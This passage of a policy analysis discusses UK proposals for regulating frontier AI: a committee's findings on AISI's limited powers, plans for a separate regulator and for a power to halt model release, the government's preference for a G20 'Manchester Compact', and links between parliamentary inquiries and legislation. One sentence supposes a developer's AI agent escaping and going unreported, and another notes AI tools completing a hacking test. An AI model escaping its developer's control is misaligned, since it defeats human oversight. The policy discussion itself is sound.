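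| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | No |
| Safety evidence before release | Partly; it can ask for evidence, but the company can release the model anyway |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No; it can ask only about incidents it suspects |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Safeguards for irreversible release, such as publishing a model's weights | No |
| Liability and redress | No |
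| Protection for whistleblowers | Partly; the law protects witnesses who give it evidence |

The committee recommends targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It argues that none of these would be enough alone. A general duty to prevent harm should become outdated more slowly than a list of banned capabilities, but a court or regulator would still have to decide what a careful developer would have done.

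MPs also propose a regulator separate from AISI. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that generally favours rapid adoption of AI, likewise argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that AISI should become independent but stay a technical body without regulatory powers. Companies may be more willing to show their models to researchers who cannot fine them. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

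Separating AISI from the regulator would reassure companies only if AISI could withhold some of its findings from the regulator. But few people would want it to withhold evidence that a model could help build a biological weapon. AISI could pass on evidence of danger and keep the rest of its research confidential. Companies would then know, before sharing a model, which results could be used against them. The regulator would still need its own technical staff, and would have to compete for them with AISI and with companies that pay far more than either body.

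The most ambitious proposal is a power to halt a model's training or release. A company can keep selling its product while it resists a subpoena, but when it needs to satisfy a regulator before a launch, every week of argument costs it money, so it has a reason to produce the evidence quickly.

Britain could use this power to block a model's release much more easily than to stop its training. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. A regulator could ban OpenAI from selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the company from training one in the United States. It could order Google DeepMind's staff in London to stop work, although Alphabet might respond by moving the work abroad. Even a successful ban on sales would not prevent someone overseas from using the model to attack a British hospital.

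The committee's report does not bind Parliament or the government, and its members will not have to find the money for a regulator. Still, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had reached a similar conclusion two months earlier, though its main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress. It called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

### Why the British government prefers an international agreement

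British ministers have considered legislation for almost three years. In February 2024 the Conservative government said that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models (Computer Weekly). Labour won power that July and promised a narrow bill, which never appeared. In the Lords debate of November 2024, a Labour peer described a plan to make companies' existing agreements with the government legally binding and to turn AISI into an arm's-length body (Hansard).

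By autumn 2026, the UK government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). But when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, proposed the ban. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

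Burnham gave a clearer answer on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of select committee chairs. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned, with much uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He then proposed four principles, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene;
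- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had just redacted an outside evaluator's report. Burnham gave the encouraging reply that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene, but he didn't say which companies would accept an examiner in their offices.

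The British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the best models if it regulated them (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

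Reynolds is right that a British law could not control the worldwide race to build more capable models, but, as Byrne replied, Parliament could still set terms for AI sold in the country. OpenAI and Google continue to sell their models in the EU under much stricter rules than Britain's, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT within a month to return to Italy. Companies might be more willing to leave Britain because it is a smaller market than the EU, but they would have less reason to leave if British rules largely matched the duties they already meet in the EU.

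Losing AISI's early access is a more serious risk. Constantin, citing the Guardian, noted that officials fear a new regulator could cause this. Early access is valuable; AISI found, for example, that two OpenAI tools could complete its hardest hacking test in five hours. But the White House interrupted that access in September 2026, when Britain had no AI law. Avoiding legislation may make the companies more cooperative, but it cannot guarantee the US government's cooperation.

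An international agreement would bind governments rather than OpenAI or Google. Unless the companies complied voluntarily, Britain would still need a law to enforce the Manchester Compact. The government could draft one now, starting with incident reporting, which would not require companies to hand over a model. It makes more sense to wait for the G20 before creating a power to halt training, which would achieve little if only one country had it.

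Ministers plan to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious cyberattacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours. That would help the government learn about attacks by AI agents. But the duty appears to fall on the organisation under attack, so a developer that noticed its own agent escaping might still not have to tell anyone. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to compare the bill with the evidence it has heard about incident reporting.

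### How inquiry and regulation depend on each other

Inquiries can lead to laws that make later inquiries easier. From 1932 to 1934, a US Senate committee investigated how banks had sold doubtful securities to the public before the stock market crash. Its hearings, best known for its lawyer Ferdinand Pecora's questioning, helped Congress pass laws that required public companies to disclose their finances and created the Securities and Exchange Commission. About 90 years later, analysts used accounts that Microsoft had to publish under those laws to estimate OpenAI's losses.

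An inquiry does not always lead to legislation. The licensing framework that two senators published after Sam Altman's testimony in 2023 never became law. Pecora's inquiry followed a financial collapse, and from March 1933 the president and a large majority in Congress wanted reform. The Democrats who take over Congress in January will face a president who can veto their bills, so their inquiries may have more influence on state laws or on a later Congress.

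Laws help inquiries by requiring companies to create records and keep them in a known place. A committee with the power to compel documents could ask a company for a particular risk summary written under California's law, or for an auditor's report under Illinois's. Such a request is much harder to evade than one for "everything relevant".

Legislators also need inquiries to find out whether a law works. The California Assembly's hearing on the Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in the state's reporting rules, which the legislature can correct. Members did not need documents from OpenAI to discover it.

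A law's confidentiality clauses largely determine whether legislators can see what companies report to regulators. Congressional committees can get confidential company records from the FTC, but California's legislators are unlikely to see companies' summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. If Britain passes an AI bill, Parliament could include a clause that lets select committees read incident reports in confidence. Before questioning a company's executives, MPs would then know how many incidents it had reported.
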